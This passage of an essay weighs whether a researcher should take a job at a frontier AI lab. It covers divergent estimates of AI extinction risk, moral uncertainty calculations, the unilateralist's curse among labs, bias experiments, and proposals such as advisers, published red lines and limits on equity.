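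Those hunches differ widely. In a tournament that began in 2022, AI experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of forecasting other events) spent months trying to persuade each other, but few changed their minds. The experts' median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. A quarter of the experts said 12% or more, and another quarter said 0.25% or less. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports a survey from December 2024 in which the middle half of researchers' estimates ran from 1% to 25%, though the question also covered extreme disempowerment.

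People normally decide whom to trust by their track records, but these are very little help in judging forecasts of rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. A judge would need to score about a hundred million forecasts by one standard method, or a trillion by another, to have a 95% chance of showing that this forecaster is the worse of the two. So a forecaster could be excellent on elections and wars while exaggerating the risk of extinction ten thousandfold, and no one could tell from the track record.

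Estimates of the danger may be exaggerated, because people who fear AI are more likely to join the safety field, where colleagues reinforce the fear. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball complains that journalists treated Coxon and Hubinger as authorities on extinction because they build the technology, a response he thinks the industry has taught people. But a person can be very good at training models without being good at predicting how those models will affect the world. Hinton, who has more standing than either of them, called 10% "not unreasonable" but also said that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate" (Harford, 2026, *The problem with P(doom)*).

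### Why a doubtful estimate still matters

These are good reasons to distrust any precise figure, whether low or high. A reader made this point in a comment on the original essay. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that restricting AI development was likely to increase the risk, and the reader asked how they could be confident of that forecast if nobody had good evidence.

A product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus replied in *a case for nuanced risk assessment* that numbers help people find where they disagree. In one example, a sceptic puts the chance of extinction at one in a million. He would raise it to one in a thousand if AI helped someone shut down the American power grid for a day, and he gives such an attack a 1% chance. The post doesn't mention that these figures are inconsistent. A 1% chance of facing a one-in-a-thousand risk is one in 100,000, ten times the sceptic's total.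 Readers couldn't have spotted this mistake if he had only called extinction "very unlikely".

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is also narrower than its title might suggest. They think a government must justify restricting people's freedom and that guesses aren't good enough for that, but they accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers. A researcher who turns down a job restricts nobody else's freedom. If anything, she owes others a justification when she accepts, because they will bear the risk. The philosopher Carissa Véliz, who thinks the wide spread of forecasts shows that people are clueless, similarly compared technology executives to the bankers of 2008, who gambled mostly with what belonged to others, in The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026).

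Even a small chance of extinction matters a great deal, and Gowers thinks lowering it by just 0.1 percentage points would be worth mathematicians' while. Suppose the researcher thinks there is a 20% chance that Hubinger's estimate of 10% is about right and an 80% chance that the superforecasters' 0.38% is. Her overall estimate is then 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 0.38%, or about 2.3%, which is 184 million expected deaths. Most of that comes from Hubinger's estimate, even though she thinks it is probably wrong.

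The lower figure of 2.3% could still change what she should do. Jones calculated a cut-off for acceptable risk if AI makes people richer without lengthening their lives. With 10% growth and γ at 2, the cut-off was 4.9%, so society should accept a 2.3% risk but reject a 10% one. With γ at 3, it was 1.9%, so society should reject both.

Narayanan and Kapoor compare worrying about tiny risks of extinction to Pascal's wager, since a large enough harm can make any probability seem decisive. That would be a fair objection to quitting over a one-in-a-trillion chance, but it is weaker at 2%, because people routinely insure their homes against less likely disasters. Someone deciding whether to help build AI still needs a reason to take the danger more seriously than an alien invasion. The attack on Hugging Face is one such reason, although it didn't show that AI agents could kill everyone.

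She can improve her estimate by watching for smaller disasters. Harford describes a project in which AI systems forecast how likely AI is to cause losses of various sizes, starting at a thousand deaths or a billion pounds. They put the chance of AI killing around a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. People can check only the forecasts of smaller losses in time to use them. If she writes down now how many of these smaller disasters she expects in the next two years, she will find it harder to explain away a higher number.

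### When moral theories disagree

Suppose she has settled on an estimate of the danger but is torn between two moral views about taking a safety job at a frontier lab. She is 60% confident in a consequentialist view that favours taking the job, and 40% confident in a deontological view on which taking it would mean helping to risk people's lives without their consent.

William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord defend one way to decide in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020). It extends expected value from uncertainty about facts to uncertainty about ethics. She gives each option a score for how choiceworthy it is on each view, meaning how strongly that view favours it, multiplies each score by her confidence in the view, and adds up the results. Here are some invented scores, including a job evaluating labs from outside:

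| | Consequentialist view (60%) | Deontological view (40%) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join the lab | +10 | −40 | −10 |
| Evaluate labs from outside | +8 | 0 | +4.8 |
| Take an unrelated job | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Joining the lab scores 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 40, which is −10. So she shouldn't join, even though she thinks joining is probably right. Joining would tie with an unrelated job if it scored −15 instead of −40 on the deontological view, because 0.4 × 15 equals 0.6 × 10.

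Nobody knows how to put the two views on a common scale. The +10 might stand for lives saved, but a deontologist who objects to wronging people isn't counting lives, so it's unclear what would make her objection four times as large. If the researcher divided all the deontological scores by ten, that view would still rank the options in the same order, but joining would now score 6 − 1.6, or +4.4, overall, which is more than the unrelated job.

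She could instead treat the theories equally by rescaling their scores so that the gap between the best and worst options is the same on each. If she could choose only between the lab and the unrelated job, she would then always follow the likelier theory, and so join the lab. But a deontologist's view that joining the lab is slightly distasteful would get as much weight as the view that it is complicity in mass killing, which seems to ignore an important difference.

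Views with enormous stakes cause a separate problem. Suppose she gives 1% credence to a view on which filling the cosmos with happy AIs matters more than anything else, and joining the lab scores +100,000 on it. That adds 1,000 to joining, which outweighs everything else in her calculation. If she also gives 1% credence to a view on which any contribution to human extinction scores −200,000, that subtracts 2,000 and reverses the result. Her career choice would then depend on the views she finds least plausible and on numbers she could easily have made ten times larger or smaller.

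A simpler policy is to act on whichever theory she finds most likely. She doesn't need a common scale for that, and she can ignore far-fetched views. But she would have to join the lab no matter how terrible joining was according to the view she gives 40%. The result also depends on how she divides the theories. Suppose she splits her consequentialism into two versions, one that counts future people and one that doesn't, and gives 30% to each. Both favour joining, but the deontological view, at 40%, is now the most likely single theory. She would have to refuse, even though her opinion of the job hasn't changed.

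The outside job avoids much of this difficulty. It has the highest expected score with the original numbers. It still scores highest if she divides the deontological scores by ten (4.8 against 4.4) or gives both theories equal influence (0.48 against 0.2). In a moral parliament, the consequentialists could accept it and give up only two points, and the deontologists would have no objection. Like the third floodgate, it may not be best on either theory, but it is close to the best on both. Someone who acts only on the theory she thinks most likely would still choose the lab.

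This works only if she can get such a job and do it well. If no outside organisation will hire her, or if she would achieve only a quarter as much at one, she again has to compare scores that have no common scale.

### When the most optimistic lab decides

A lab that misjudges the danger can do far more harm than one employee who does. In the earlier example of ten labs, a single optimist was enough for a launch. This is an example of the problem described in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013). The curse can arise whenever several people can each take a step that affects everybody, even if they all want the common good.

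Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, compares the unilateralist's curse with the winner's curse at auctions. Everyone else thought the item was worth less than the winner did, so she may well have paid too much. A lab that is the only one to think a launch is safe should similarly worry that it is mistaken.

If each of five labs has an independent 20% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system safe and launching it, the chance that at least one does so is 67%.

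Real labs' errors would be correlated, which lowers this figure. At the extreme, they all make the same judgement, and the chance of a launch falls to 20%. In between, suppose they all rely on the same evidence half the time and judge independently the other half. The table also shows what would happen if no lab could launch until three of the five agreed that it was safe:

| How the labs judge | Any lab can launch alone | Three of five must agree |
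|---|---|---|
| Independently | 67% | 6% |
| Same evidence half the time | 44% | 13% |
| Always identically | 20% | 20% |

When labs think alike, an optimistic outlier is less of a danger, but a vote also protects less, because if all five labs rely on the same flawed test, their agreement adds no evidence. An outside panel would help most if it used different tests and included some members from outside the labs.

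The later version of the paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), proposes a principle that discourages people from acting alone in such situations. Effective Altruism Concepts' *unilateralists curse* lists ways to follow it, such as setting up a group procedure, talking to the others before acting, or deferring to what they believe or do.

Conformity can do harm. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and his co-authors concede that the historical record doesn't clearly support their principle. Dissidents and inventors have often been right when most people around them were wrong. A veto can also block a safe system. If each of five labs had an independent 20% chance of wrongly objecting, a rule that let any one of them block the launch would stop it 67% of the time. On Bostrom's figures for ageing and disease, a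 long delay of that kind could lead to many deaths.

A mistaken launch of superintelligence, though, may be irreversible, while a panel can reverse a mistaken refusal the next year. That is a good reason to require agreement for a launch but not for everything else. Coxon's resignation, for example, couldn't kill anyone, so he didn't need the industry's permission to resign.

A milder version of the curse applies to accepting a job. If nine equally qualified people have turned down a post because they thought the work was wrong, then before accepting, the tenth should ask what they noticed. She learns nothing about the ethics if they turned it down for reasons unrelated to the work, such as not wanting to move to San Francisco.

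### How interests affect judgement

People also tend to reach conclusions that suit them, even when they are trying to be accurate. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues had pairs of participants negotiate over a lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist wanted $100,000. Before negotiating, each participant guessed what a real judge had awarded and could earn a bonus for an accurate guess.

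In pairs who learned which side they were on before reading the case file, the motorcyclist's side guessed about $18,600 more than the other side on average, and 28% of the pairs failed to settle. In pairs who read the file first, the gap was about $6,900, and 6% failed to settle. Much of the bias therefore came from how people read the evidence once they knew what they wanted it to show.

Warning people about the bias didn't help in related experiments, because they tended to expect it in their opponent and not in themselves. Asking them to list the weaknesses in their own case cut the gap from about $21,800 to $4,700.

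People can also protect their interests by avoiding information about how their choices affect others. Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang tested this in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (2007). Participants could take $6 and leave a stranger $1, or they could each get $5. When they could see both people's payments, 74% chose the equal split. In another version they could see only their own payments, and the $6 option might or might not hurt the stranger. They could find out for free by clicking a button, but 44% didn't. When the hidden payments were the same as in the first version, only 38% chose the equal split. Gowers's reluctance to read about AI was probably quite ordinary.

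These were small laboratory games, so they can't show how much a salary of several hundred thousand dollars would bias someone's estimate of the risk of extinction. But they suggest that a researcher shouldn't be reassured by feeling unbiased. Her critics have interests too. Someone who has built a career on warning about AI would find it awkward to conclude that the danger was small.

The experiments also suggest that she should read the arguments and write down her estimate before she knows what a lab would pay her, since the negotiators who read the file before learning their side were less biased. She should also write out the best case against taking the job, not just remind herself that she might be biased.

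### Advisers, red lines and shares

In his debate with Chan, Pace proposed a stronger check for anyone joining a lab. The new employee would choose three advisers, meet them every quarter, and promise to resign if any two told them to. Pace suggested himself, Chan and Daniel Kokotajlo, whose resignation from OpenAI had been influential, as advisers. Before starting, the employee would also publish their red lines, the conditions under which they would quit. If a lab refused to hire anyone with such an arrangement, Pace would see that as a sign that nobody could work there ethically.

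Chan doubted that people would agree to this, or that labs would hire them if they did. He called tripwires "pretty fake", because few people commit themselves explicitly and he didn't think those who do are very good at keeping their word. Both men thought people could test the disagreement, and Pace wanted to try the idea on people considering such jobs.

The proposal could help a great deal if people kept to it. Suppose that when she ought to quit, she would stay 40% of the time and each adviser would miss the problem 20% of the time. If the advisers' mistakes were independent, at least two of the three would miss it only about 10% of the time. But they may know little beyond what she tells them. If confidentiality rules stop her from describing the worst evidence, or she describes it in a reassuring way, all three will make the same mistake. So she should pick people who disagree with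 one another and have other sources inside the industry. A lab might fairly object that it has secrets to protect, but it could let her consult advisers who had signed the same confidentiality agreement as its staff.

An employee's published red lines work best when other people can tell whether the company has crossed them. "I'll leave if the company becomes reckless" lets her decide later what counts as reckless, when friends at work and a new house may make her reluctant to leave. "I'll leave if the company releases a model that failed its containment test" is much clearer, although the company could change the test. No list will cover every danger, so she needs advisers for the cases she didn't foresee. If she is the person who can fix the fault, she might be most useful to the public just after the company crosses a line. For safety staff, it may therefore be better if crossing a line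 triggers an immediate vote by the advisers instead of an automatic resignation.

Limiting her equity directly reduces her financial motive. If she owns $2 million of shares and a delayed launch would cut their price by 10%, she would be recommending a delay that would cost her $200,000. She could refuse the shares, sell them as soon as the company allows, or pledge them to charity. A pledge removes her personal gain, but she may still want the price to rise for the charities' sake. If she refuses the shares, she gives up money she might have given to people working to reduce the danger.

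Labs would do better to replace safety staff's shares with cash of equal value. If they only took the shares away, safety researchers would earn much less than their colleagues, and some would move to capability work. A researcher paid in cash could still fear losing a good salary or annoying friends at work, and those fears may affect her more than the share price does. Limits on owning shares would do more good if they applied to executives, who usually own far more of the company and make the final decision to launch.
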